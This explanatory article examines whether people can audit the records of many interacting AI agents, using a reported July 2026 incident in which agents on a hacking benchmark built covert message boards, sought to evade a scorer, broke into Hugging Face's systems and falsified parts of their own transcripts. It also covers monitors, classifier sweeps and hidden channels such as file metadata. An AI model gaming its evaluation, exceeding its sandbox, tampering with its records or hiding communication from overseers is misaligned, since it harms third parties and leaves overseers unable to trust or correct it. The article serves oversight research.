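# Can human analysts audit the logs of many interacting AI agents?

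## What it means to audit the records of many AI agents

An audit of AI agents is a review of the records they left behind to establish what they did, why they did it, and whether anything is missing. An agent here is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Researchers already audit single agents, often just to check that a test measured what they intended. Auditing large groups of agents is a newer problem. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, running simultaneously and exchanging messages, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside investigators then tried to work out from the records what had happened.

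### What one agent leaves behind

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that uses tools and runs in a loop. The model picks an action, a tool carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again. The record of one such run is a transcript. The invented transcript below, much shorter than any real one, is from an agent that has to correct a sales figure.

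| Line | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task | Find out why the March sales total is too low, and correct it. |
| 2 | Reasoning | Rows may be missing. Count them first. |
| 3 | Action | Count the rows in the March file. |
| 4 | Result | 4,112 rows |
| 5 | Reasoning | February had 4,950. Note from K7 in the shared folder: "v2 is the good one". Use v2. |
| 6 | Action | Replace the March file with version 2. |
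| 7 | Result | Done |

Lines 2 and 5 are the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Whether a transcript includes this reasoning depends on the model and the set-up. Engineers measure a transcript's length in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so this transcript is roughly a hundred tokens long. Transcripts from the July 2026 incident often ran to many millions of tokens. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window, so an investigator who uses an AI model to read the transcripts soon runs into a limit too.

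The seven lines are easy to follow, but they don't show whether line 6 repaired the sales figures or ruined them. That depends on who K7 is and what K7 did to version 2. If K7 is another agent, the answer is probably in K7's transcript, but understanding that transcript may require a note from a third agent. An auditor of two agents can open the other transcript, but an auditor of a thousand has to find the right one first, and may also need the messages between agents and the logs of the servers and networks they used.

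### Audits, monitoring and the four questions

Monitoring means checking agents' activity while it happens, so that a person or a program can stop it. The same software can often be used for both monitoring and auditing, and Dubois and colleagues note that an automated scanner can run during the agent's work or afterwards. A monitor has to judge line 6 before the old file is gone, with only lines 1 to 5 as context, whereas an auditor has the whole transcript and hindsight but can no longer prevent anything.

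OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes examples of both monitoring and auditing. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can monitor agents by reviewing actions that need elevated permissions before they run. This reviewer was not switched on for the agents in the incident. Afterwards, OpenAI searched millions of past runs for similar misconduct, and by then it knew much better what to search for. It also tried the Codex reviewer on some of the runs from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This result is encouraging for monitoring but helps auditing less, because a list of flagged actions does not fully explain what the agents were doing together.

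Such an account has to answer four questions.

- **What happened?** The auditor needs the events in order, and so needs to know when each one took place.
- **Which agents did it?** Each action has to lead back to one particular run. Names alone are weak evidence: on the message board in the July incident any agent could post under any name, and one agent impersonated another by accident.
- **Why did they do it?** This can mean the reasons that an agent wrote down, which a transcript may contain. It can also mean whatever in the model's training produced the behaviour, which the transcript of a single run cannot settle.
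- **Are the records complete?** If K7's transcript is missing, the auditor may get the first three answers wrong without noticing.

Answering "why" in the second sense requires a lot of access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the evaluation group METR wants outside researchers to have complete transcripts and also to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data.

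### The July 2026 incident

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a target program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to extract a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Nearly all the agents relevant here ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer closed off from the rest of the network, and OpenAI meant the agents to have no contact with one another.

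Many of the tasks had no solution as set. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's makers that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible, because a flaw in a program does not always give an attacker a way in. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These figures seem inconsistent, since an impossible task should also be unsolved. Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so an impossible task could be counted as solved. Of the tasks that agents went on to discuss with one another, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

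Agents that were stuck started looking for ways to cheat, and one of the few places open to them was a shared server they could download software from. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes there for others to read, and it posted a request for help. About 1,200 agents eventually found this improvised message board. By the end of 13 July, they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

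Cotra recounts in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* episode that within four hours of the board's creation, the agents had found and confirmed a way to produce the right flag for any task without attacking the target. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those flags. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. The agents spent the following days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had never implemented.

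The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Agents most often said they joined because data stored there might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. On 11 July agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds dropped other projects to take part. About 700 joined the attack in all. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. The investigators never established why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI connected its own agents with the break-in. It had investigated earlier alerts in its research systems on 27 June and 5 July, and then let the tests continue or resume.

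### The outside investigation and its terms

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They visited OpenAI's offices three times between 29 July and 16 August, for six days in total. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers there and eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, from a collection that OpenAI enlarged during the investigation. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

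The two sides had agreed on seven questions, which concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. These cover the first three questions of an audit fairly well, if "why" means the agents' written reasons. None of them covered whether the records were complete. The investigators raised that issue in their drafts, and it became a main reason for the second and third visits.

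On paper the period under review ran from 26 June to 13 July. In practice it was 7 to 13 July, because virtually all the transcripts dated from those days. A good deal therefore fell outside:

- the message boards that agents had been building during training since May
- the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July
- the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response
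- how training had produced the behaviour in the first place

The investigators also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or search OpenAI's systems directly. They asked OpenAI for data, which it supplied.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published text, although the investigators kept the right to broadly describe the scope and terms of the work. Their private version quoted more than a hundred passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some quantities, including details of how long the transcripts were. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the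 analysis. They also admit that they made some drafting and editing decisions partly out of worry that companies may be less willing to invite such an inquiry after seeing another company come out of one badly.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms of this arrangement extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had let the researchers in voluntarily. Both points seem fair. The redactions prevent readers of the public report from checking the evidence, but they matter less to the question of whether people can understand such records at all. OpenAI attested that it gave the investigators unredacted transcripts, and they noticed no sign to the contrary,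 but they still struggled to understand the records.

### Practical inscrutability

Practical inscrutability is the condition in which records exist and could in principle be read, but nobody can understand them with the people and time available. It differs from the better-known problem of opacity in a model's internal computation. A model computes an answer through an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the intermediate numbers (the "activations") have no plain meaning that a person could look up. A transcript is written in words, so analysts can more or less read every line, but they can't understand the whole in the time they have.

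The "more or less" deserves an example. This was the first message on the board:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

Most of the message is English. The agent was stuck on a task whose target had "PhaseOne" in its name, and "no consumer" meant that no other part of the program used the flaw's output, so the flaw led nowhere. The investigators kept seeing the word PHASEONE in the records and at first thought it was a phase of some large joint project. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. To understand the message, they needed to know who had written it and what that agent was working on. This information was in a different record, so reading the message more closely would not have helped them much.

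Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, later wrote on X that the agents' use of natural language had made the job easier, and that future models may do most or all of their reasoning in activations. An auditor would then face both problems.

The definition also depends on how many people do the audit and how long they have. Three people might be unable to audit the same 1,300 transcripts in six days that fifty people could audit in a year. Nobody has tried the larger audit, so nobody knows how much of the difficulty in this case came from a shortage of time.

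### Two claims to keep apart

One claim is that people cannot read all the records. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts alone would fill roughly 10,000 novels, and Dubois and colleagues treat it as obvious that nobody reads every transcript in a large dataset. This alone isn't very alarming, because financial auditors don't read every invoice either, but rely on samples and assistants.

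The other, much stronger claim is that people cannot reach a reliable understanding even with the help of sampling, software or other AI models. It does not follow from the first claim. Greenblatt's account bears on both. He wrote that the volume of data made the incident impossible to understand without heavy use of AI tools. But the tools' output was often wrong, overconfident, very hard to follow or missing key details, and until almost the end the investigators lacked parts of the story that they now consider central. Sloan's *Digital pantograph* adds a reason to expect trouble even from accurate tools. A person who reads documents also comes away with new questions, while a model that reads them to answer questions returns only the answers.

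Still, Greenblatt thinks the team mapped the overall story and got a pretty good picture of how the agents reasoned on some important topics. Wijk and colleagues are less confident in their findings than they would be for a simpler incident. They also believe that a reasonable human researcher, with similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the mistakes their AI assistants made. If that is right, the difficulty came much more from the available readers than from the records.

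The distinction affects what a company should do. If only the first claim is true, more computing power and better samples would help a lot. If the second is also true, spending on them would produce a longer analysis, but the auditors still couldn't vouch for it.

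## How long people would take to read the records, and what they would miss

Four numbers determine how long people would need to read a set of transcripts from beginning to end:

*reading hours = (number of transcripts × tokens in each × words per token) ÷ (words read per minute × 60)*

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At 0.75 words per token, a one-million-token transcript of a single agent's run holds 750,000 words, which would take a person 52.5 hours to read, more than a working week.

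### The July incident

This estimate assumes that each July transcript is one million tokens long, because the exact lengths are not available. The assumption is cautious, since Wijk and colleagues often found transcripts with many millions of tokens. It also fits Albergotti's comparison with 10,000 novels, because 1,300 transcripts of that length hold 975 million words, or 97,500 words per novel. The table also shows the result for five million tokens each, and assumes 2,000 working hours per year.

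| Assumed tokens per transcript | Total words | Reading hours | Years for one full-time reader | Share ten analysts could read in four 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 975 million | 68,000 | 34 | 2.3% |
| 5 million | 4.9 billion | 341,000 | 171 | 0.5% |

The investigators had much less time than this. If all three had read for twelve hours a day during their six days at OpenAI, they would have finished four transcripts. Instead, they read many of the board's messages and parts of many transcripts. Analysis agents, the AI agents they used to read and summarise the records, had usually chosen these parts.

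The analysis agents' summaries alone ran to well over a thousand pages, and a person would take about 35 hours to read a thousand pages of 500 words each. The investigators also ran twelve classifier sweeps, each using a model to check every part of every transcript for one kind of behaviour. They didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of these sweeps.

Dividing the records among many readers would probably be a bigger obstacle than the cost. About 430 people could read the smaller total in four weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour, they would cost $6.8 million, which a large AI company could afford after a serious incident. But each person would have read only about three transcripts. The line that explains a puzzling message would usually be in a transcript that somebody else had read, and neither reader would know to contact the other. With more readers, the reading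 would finish sooner, but combining what they learned would take longer.

The estimate is rough in other ways too. Brysbaert's figure of 238 words a minute is for ordinary prose, and he found that people read fiction faster, at 260 words a minute, because its words are shorter. Transcripts are full of code, file paths and messages in long strings of capitals, so 238 words a minute is probably too fast, especially for someone who is taking notes. Code also tends to break into more tokens per word than prose does, so a million tokens may hold fewer than 750,000 words. The first error would make 34 years too low and the second would make it too high, but only a very large error would bring it down to something that a small team could manage.

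### Agents that are still running

In an audit, the agents have finished, so the amount of text is fixed. A company that wanted people to read everything its agents did in real time would need a permanent staff, whose size can be calculated with the same formula.

A full-time reader gets through 571,200 words in a 40-hour week, or about 762,000 tokens. Spread over all seven days, that is 109,000 tokens a day. So

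*full-time readers per agent = tokens added to the transcript per day ÷ 109,000*

One reader can keep up with one agent if the transcript grows by no more than about 1.3 tokens per second, averaged around the clock. An agent that adds a million tokens a day needs nine readers, and one that adds five million needs 46. The token counts include everything tools return to the agent as well as what the model writes, so a transcript can grow quickly even when the model writes little.

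In July, a single agent could produce far more text than one person could keep up with. A transcript that reached three million tokens between 7 and 13 July must have grown by at least 430,000 tokens a day, which would have taken four people to read. If 20,000 of the agents in that evaluation had produced text at this rate, OpenAI would have needed nearly 80,000 readers.

OpenAI searched millions of past runs after the incident. If those runs averaged 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the cautious figure for July, one person would need about 2,600 years to read a million of them.

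Because reading speed stays the same, a company that doubles its agents' output has to double its readers too. It would probably give up on having people read the records long before it ran out of candidates to hire, since at nine readers per agent it might do better to have the readers do the agent's work.

### Skimming

Much of a transcript is repetitive, because agents rerun the same commands, print the same files and restate their plans. A fair estimate of reading time should therefore allow for skimming, some of which was easy in the July records. The part of the server that served as the main message board held about 1.2 million entries by the agents. Most were fragments of files, which the agents had cut up because each entry could hold only a little text. The investigators sorted the entries into about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, with perhaps a few thousand more messages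 left unsorted. This reduced the number of items to about a seventeenth of the original while losing very little.

If the messages average 25 words, one person could read all 63,000 in about 110 hours, or just under three working weeks. So people could have read the board, but they would often have needed the transcripts to understand it, as with the PHASEONE message.

If skimming also saved nine tenths of the work on the transcripts, the smaller total would fall from 68,000 hours to 6,800. Ten analysts would then cover 23% of it in four weeks and all of it in 17 weeks, which would make reviewing a single serious incident feasible, though expensive. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, the same ten people would need more than a year and a half. Skimming helps less with agents that are still running. An agent that adds a million tokens a day would still need one person reading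 full time, and a company with a thousand such agents would need about a thousand readers.

The hard part is deciding which nine lines out of ten to skip. File fragments are easy to set aside because they look alike and a program can reassemble them. In the rest of a transcript, readers are much less able to tell from a line's appearance whether it matters.

Early on 9 July, for example, an agent asked on the board whether anyone else had seen a certain kind of crash and restart. The agent believed that the restart had got its target program running again, and other agents were hoping to swap their unsolvable targets for solvable copies. Someone skimming that day's messages could reasonably take the question to be about a routine technical fault. Several of the agents then began trying to cause restarts on purpose. One volunteered for a risky test and never posted again, and its transcript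 ends right after the test. By 12 July an agent had built an automated system to record when restarts happened. The restarts also matter to an auditor because they wiped parts of the agents' transcripts.

The first question gives no sign that it will lead to all this, so a reader could reasonably skip it. They would then have to come back to it later, if they remembered it was there. Skimming the records twice would help, once to learn what happened and again to find how it began, but the second pass would use up some of the time saved by skimming.

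Lines that look routine can also be important. In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents had falsified the recorded results of some of their own actions, mostly as small tests. In one of these, the agent appears to run a command that should print one word, but the transcript shows a different word. Anyone who compares the two lines can see that something is wrong, but someone skimming would pass over a harmless command with a one-word result.

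### Attention over long hours

Even with enough hours, people overlook things. Systematic research on this began in the Second World War because British airborne radar observers searching for submarines, though well trained and motivated, were missing more signals as their flights went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he did so in the laboratory.

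In Mackworth's Clock Test, published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. According to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Later studies found the same decline in many other tasks, and in most of them it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

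Mackworth also tested remedies. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that telling auditors to concentrate may not help either.

The decline probably carries over only partly to transcripts. A double step on a dial is gone in a moment, but a line of text stays on the page, so a reader can take a break without missing it. The evidence on more complex tasks is also mixed. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance dropped from the first signal. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch and found little or no decline over several hours. Reading transcripts takes considerable thought, so it may be closer to Adams's tasks. Adams's observers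 still missed many signals, but at a steady rate.

Two other findings seem more relevant to an audit. The first is that people detect fewer signals when unimportant events arrive faster. A reader who skims ten times as much text per hour also sees ten times as many unimportant lines. So the tenfold saving in the previous calculation may reduce accuracy somewhat, even if the reader doesn't deliberately skip anything important. Nobody seems to have measured by how much.

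The other concerns why detection falls. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether tired observers see less or become less willing to report what they are unsure of, and *The vigilance decrement* adds the possibility that they stop looking for a while. Reluctance to report is quite plausible in an auditor. Each doubtful passage may take hours to follow up through other agents' transcripts, and someone whose last twenty suspicions came to nothing may let the next one go. Requiring readers to mark anything doubtful would correct this, but it would add many more hours of follow-up.

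Feedback is the hardest of Mackworth's remedies to supply, because nobody knows which passages an auditor has overlooked. In Mackworth's test, the experimenter knew when the pointer had made a double step. A manager could plant passages whose meaning is known and tell auditors when they miss one. A similar method has worked in research on rare targets, though it had a side effect.

### Rare events

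People are much more likely to miss something that seldom appears. Radiologists first raised this concern, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues brought it into visual search research with a 2005 laboratory study. Participants in such experiments look at a series of images and say whether each contains a target. Untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of the targets when a target appears in 10% of the images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which draws on that study and later ones.

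Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect is stubborn and that radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rates this far apart must depend on a lot besides how rare the targets are, so they are a poor basis for estimating how much a transcript reader would miss.

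The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The same people were playing the same game, so a general lack of skill can't explain the gap.

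Some of what an auditor looks for is at least this rare. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered telling a human about the attack. They found between three and six real examples, and none of those agents told a human. That is between 0.2% and 0.5% of transcripts, similar to the share of mammograms that show cancer. But a transcript takes far longer to read than a mammogram. At a million tokens each, the July transcripts would take a person 52 hours apiece to read in full, so the reader would go between 11,000 and 23,000 hours, or six to eleven years of work, from one example to the next.

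No laboratory keeps its volunteers that long, so the experiments can't show what proportion such a reader would miss. Their participants also judge each image within seconds. Some of the misses are slips that people correct if they can change their last answer, as a transcript reader always can. Yet when Wolfe and colleagues forced searchers to respond more slowly, detection did not improve.

A more recent explanation applies more easily to reading logs. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and recorded how often their minds wandered. The researchers attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. If attention drifts during a short laboratory task, an analyst's will surely drift during the fourth hour of reading about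 an agent reinstalling software.

A screener knows roughly what a knife looks like, but an auditor may not know what to look for. The July investigators did not know at the start that agents had falsified results in their own transcripts. Their first sweep for deception missed this, and they wrote a separate sweep for tampering only on their third visit, after follow-up work had found some examples. A person who had read a hundred transcripts before then might have seen several falsified results without noticing anything wrong.

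Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the misses, including having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers received feedback. Planting known passages in transcripts is a similar method and would take little effort to try. However, the bursts also made searchers raise more false alarms. These may take much longer to check in an audit of interacting agents than in baggage screening, because an analyst may have to spend a week reading another agent's transcript instead of opening a suitcase.

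### Disagreement between readers

Two people can read the same passage of a transcript with full attention and disagree about whether anything went wrong. Several groups of researchers have measured this disagreement while studying why teams of AI agents fail at ordinary tasks such as writing software.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 150 transcripts from five multi-agent systems. The transcripts averaged over 15,000 lines. At eight words a line, a person would need about eight and a half hours to read one. Six annotators read them, noted what went wrong, and grouped their notes into a list of failure types. Three of them then independently applied the list to five transcripts to see whether they would agree.

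They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters a lot when faults are rare. If two readers each mark a fault in 10% of transcripts, they would agree on 82% of the transcripts by chance alone, mostly because neither marked the fault.

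The first round gave a kappa of 0.24. In the example with the 10% fault, the second reader would mark the fault in about a third of the cases where the first reader did. The annotators then discussed the five transcripts and revised their list of failure types, splitting some, merging or dropping others, and rewriting definitions until they agreed on every label. On five new transcripts they scored 0.92 at the first attempt, and on another five 0.84. At the average of these two scores, 0.88, the second reader in the example would confirm about nine out of ten of the first reader's findings.

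With settled definitions, people can agree very well about what happened in a long transcript with several agents, which helps anyone who repeatedly audits the same kind of system. However, each round of the test used only five transcripts, and the people who scored 0.92 had just settled the definitions by arguing over them. New readers given the finished list might do worse. An investigation of an unfamiliar incident also starts without a list, so agreement in its first weeks would probably be closer to that of the round that scored 0.24.

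*Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives some idea of how well readers do when they get guidance beforehand. Three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds practised on examples and then sorted failures into four categories. Their agreement on the main category was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two people. All three chose exactly the same point of failure in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. A fourth annotator then reviewed everything and could overrule the other three. Reading each transcript four times is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but one person would need about 137 years to do that for the July transcripts.

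Other studies save effort by dividing up the transcripts. In both *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators each took a share of the failed runs. For each run, they named the agent most responsible and the step where the failure began, and marked the cases they were unsure of. They settled those cases together, then checked samples of one another's work. The final labels in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* are all unanimous, but agreement after a discussion is much weaker evidence than agreement before it, because a confident annotator can persuade the others to accept a wrong label.

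*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead keeps the disagreements among its three experts, who were hired through the freelance platform Upwork. Each expert had to explain what went wrong and what the agent should have done. They could reasonably pick different steps as the cause, because they had different ideas of the right way to do the task. If one agent passes on a bad file and another uses it without checking, analysts could justifiably blame either one. An audit of hundreds of agents will contain many such cases, and more careful reading won't settle them.

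Definitions can also bias readers, who tend to find what is on the list they are given. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) guards against this by giving each of 200 failed runs to three annotators, who describe what went wrong in their own words before they see the list of categories. The researchers can then check how many of the problems the annotators noticed fit the list. This order seems right for an incident like July's, though it means more work for each reader.

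### What a second reader adds

Since people miss things and disagree, the usual safeguard is to have a second person read the same material. The second reader has to work alone. Pairs who searched together in Wolfe's experiments did no better than single searchers, and if two readers confer, their results don't show how often each would have been wrong alone. A second reader therefore doubles the reading time, raising the smaller July total from 68,000 hours to 137,000, or 68 working years.

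*MASIF* (2026) is one of the few papers to measure what people find in those extra hours. An AI model had searched 1,828 transcripts of agent teams for faults in individual steps. Two annotators then independently checked 45 of the transcripts. They were very consistent about the faults that the model had already marked. Of the 73 that both reviewed, both kept 64, and none was rejected by both. They also looked for faults that the model had missed and found 21 between them, but only five of these were on both annotators' lists.

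People thus seem far better at judging a passage pointed out to them than at finding it themselves. The 16 faults that only one annotator reported could be real faults that the other missed, or they could be mistakes. If they are all real, a method biologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of how many faults both annotators missed. If each annotator found 13 of the 21, the second found five of the first's 13, which suggests that the second catches about 38% of faults. If that rate holds for all the faults, there were about 34, and both annotators missed about 13 of them.

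The estimate is uncertain because it assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that the annotators' misses are unrelated. If some faults are hard for everybody, which seems likely, the true number of faults is higher. If some of the 16 were mistakes, it is lower. The model had already missed these faults, so they may have been harder to find than average. If the 38% rate is roughly right for faults of this kind, two readers would find 62% of them, three would find 77%, and it would take five to find more than 90%.

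Reading the July transcripts five times, at a million tokens per transcript, would take about 170 years. A team could have second readers check only the passages that the first reader marked, where agreement is high and there is less to read. This would catch many false alarms, but it would not catch the faults that the first reader missed.

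## Finding all the relevant records, and what a sample can show

Analysts have to find the transcripts of an incident before they can read them. OpenAI had no ready-made list of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board in July, so its staff had to search the transcripts for words that a participant would probably have written or read.

The coverage of such a search is the share of the relevant activity that the returned transcripts contain. Auditors who don't know the coverage can't tell whether a gap in their account means that nothing happened or that they didn't receive the relevant transcripts.

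### Why different searches return different agents

OpenAI selected transcripts for the investigators in two ways. For the first two visits, it searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the vulnerabilities that agents had exploited, and found about 285 transcripts. For the third visit, it ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the main board's address followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. According to Wijk and colleagues, this search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

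The two sets together held about 1,300 transcripts, so only about 180 can have been in both. The search for signs of intrusion therefore missed about 1,000 transcripts of agents that used the board, and the simpler search missed about 100 transcripts that showed signs of intrusion. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that no simple query returns all the agents involved and that different keyword searches return slightly different sets, though these two sets differed greatly.

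It is also a little puzzling, because the board's address was one of the terms in the intrusion search. OpenAI may have required several signs at once, or searched only some of the runs.

Both searches were valid. An agent could spend days on the board without touching Hugging Face, or pick up stolen credentials elsewhere without ever opening the board. Which kind of agent counts as involved depends on whether the audit is about the break-in or the cooperation that led to it. The investigators learned how much cooperation there had been only by looking at the transcripts.

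The agents also communicated in several places. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) lists a board set up about five hours before the main one, two more boards on the same software server, and at least two places on the open internet, including datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication on the server. The investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully. The estimate leaves out the open internet, but the investigators' scans of the transcripts suggested that only a small minority of the communication took place there.

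The investigators found one of these channels by luck. Their classifier sweep for communication outside the main board found several examples, but it missed agents that were passing messages in the descriptive fields attached to stored files. The investigators found those agents in another sweep, for attempts to delete or change messages.

OpenAI reports that its staff disabled 311 storage areas on the server on 20 July because agents had used them as message boards. Some of these may date from after 13 July, when the period under review ended. That is still a lot of places to check, so anyone who starts from a single board probably needs some evidence that the others matter less.

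A company's list of the models it is running can be incomplete, even during an emergency. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version from that family still running, which had been handling little traffic. Staff could surely miss a few transcripts in the same way.

### Activity missing from the transcripts

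Even the transcripts that the searches returned are missing some activity. Resets, the restarts that wiped parts of transcripts, also erased the agent's latest memories, but any messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent noted in its reasoning that it was looking at messages it had written but did not remember sending.

Wijk and colleagues first estimated that resets had wiped 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the board. They thought this overstated the loss of actual activity, which they put at 3 to 4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the adjustment, so readers can't check it.

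Other transcripts stop too early, and the investigators don't know how many. In one case, an agent's message appeared on the board two hours after its transcript ended. In another, an agent's script was still posting about three and a half hours after the transcript's last message. The agent was probably still running too, but it may have stopped and left the script running.

The loss of a few per cent matters because it was not spread evenly across the week. The resets came in waves, and two large waves struck late on 10 July and early on 11 July, close to when agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. Early cut-offs also remove the end of a run, when an agent submits its answer. The investigators think this is partly why their sweeps found less about submissions than they had expected. They did not establish which cheats the agents finally used.

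The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the software server. The replacement removed earlier messages from the live system, although OpenAI kept the old server's storage.

Agents had also made small deliberate falsifications in at least 96 of the transcripts, but the coverage problem would exist without them.

### How the investigators measured coverage

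The investigators began on 29 July with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the board, containing about 150,000 entries. They asked for more, and before they left on 31 July, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries, but the entries arrived late that day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was.

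On 3 August they proposed a broader collection. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take much longer. On their second visit they therefore worked with the same 285 transcripts, but this time they found a way to measure what was missing.

They picked messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. A good enough search will find the writer if its transcript is in the set, so the share of messages matched to a writer estimates the set's coverage. The method works because OpenAI had copied the board from the server separately from its search for transcripts, so the board included messages from agents whose transcripts were missing.

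In the first trial, 15 of 100 random messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly for the writers of the same 15 and found six. The original search had missed at least half of the writers it could have found, so a result from this method is better read as a minimum. The sample is also very small. With three successes out of 15, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to nearly 50%.

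OpenAI then repeated the check on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 random messages, kept about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. With 300 messages, chance would move the result by only about five percentage points either way. After allowing for some writers that the search had missed, OpenAI and the investigators estimated coverage at roughly 30%.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra described this as 30% of the agents on the board, but the check counts messages, and some agents post far more than others. Of the 1,196 agents the later search returned, only about 180 (15%) were in the earlier set. If nearly all of those 180 joined the attack, they made up about a quarter of the 700 attackers, which would fit OpenAI's result. Coverage of the board's other activity was probably lower than 30%, because OpenAI chose transcripts that showed signs of the attack.

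Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggested that without this one check the investigators might have missed the scope of the incident. They had asked for broader data before running the check, so they would probably have remained cautious without it. But the check gave them a number to support their suspicion, and OpenAI could reproduce it. On 12 August, OpenAI sent them its own result and invited them back to analyse a more complete dataset.

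On the third visit they drew another 100 messages, this time counting messages on any subject, not just the attack. An analysis agent traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. For six more it found the agent but not the action. Three of those six were written after the agent's transcript ended, and resets had erased the part of the transcript that would have contained two others.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. The estimate of a bit over 90% fits the sample well, since 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true share between 86% and 97%. The claim of well over 95% is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support, because 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share as low as 95%.

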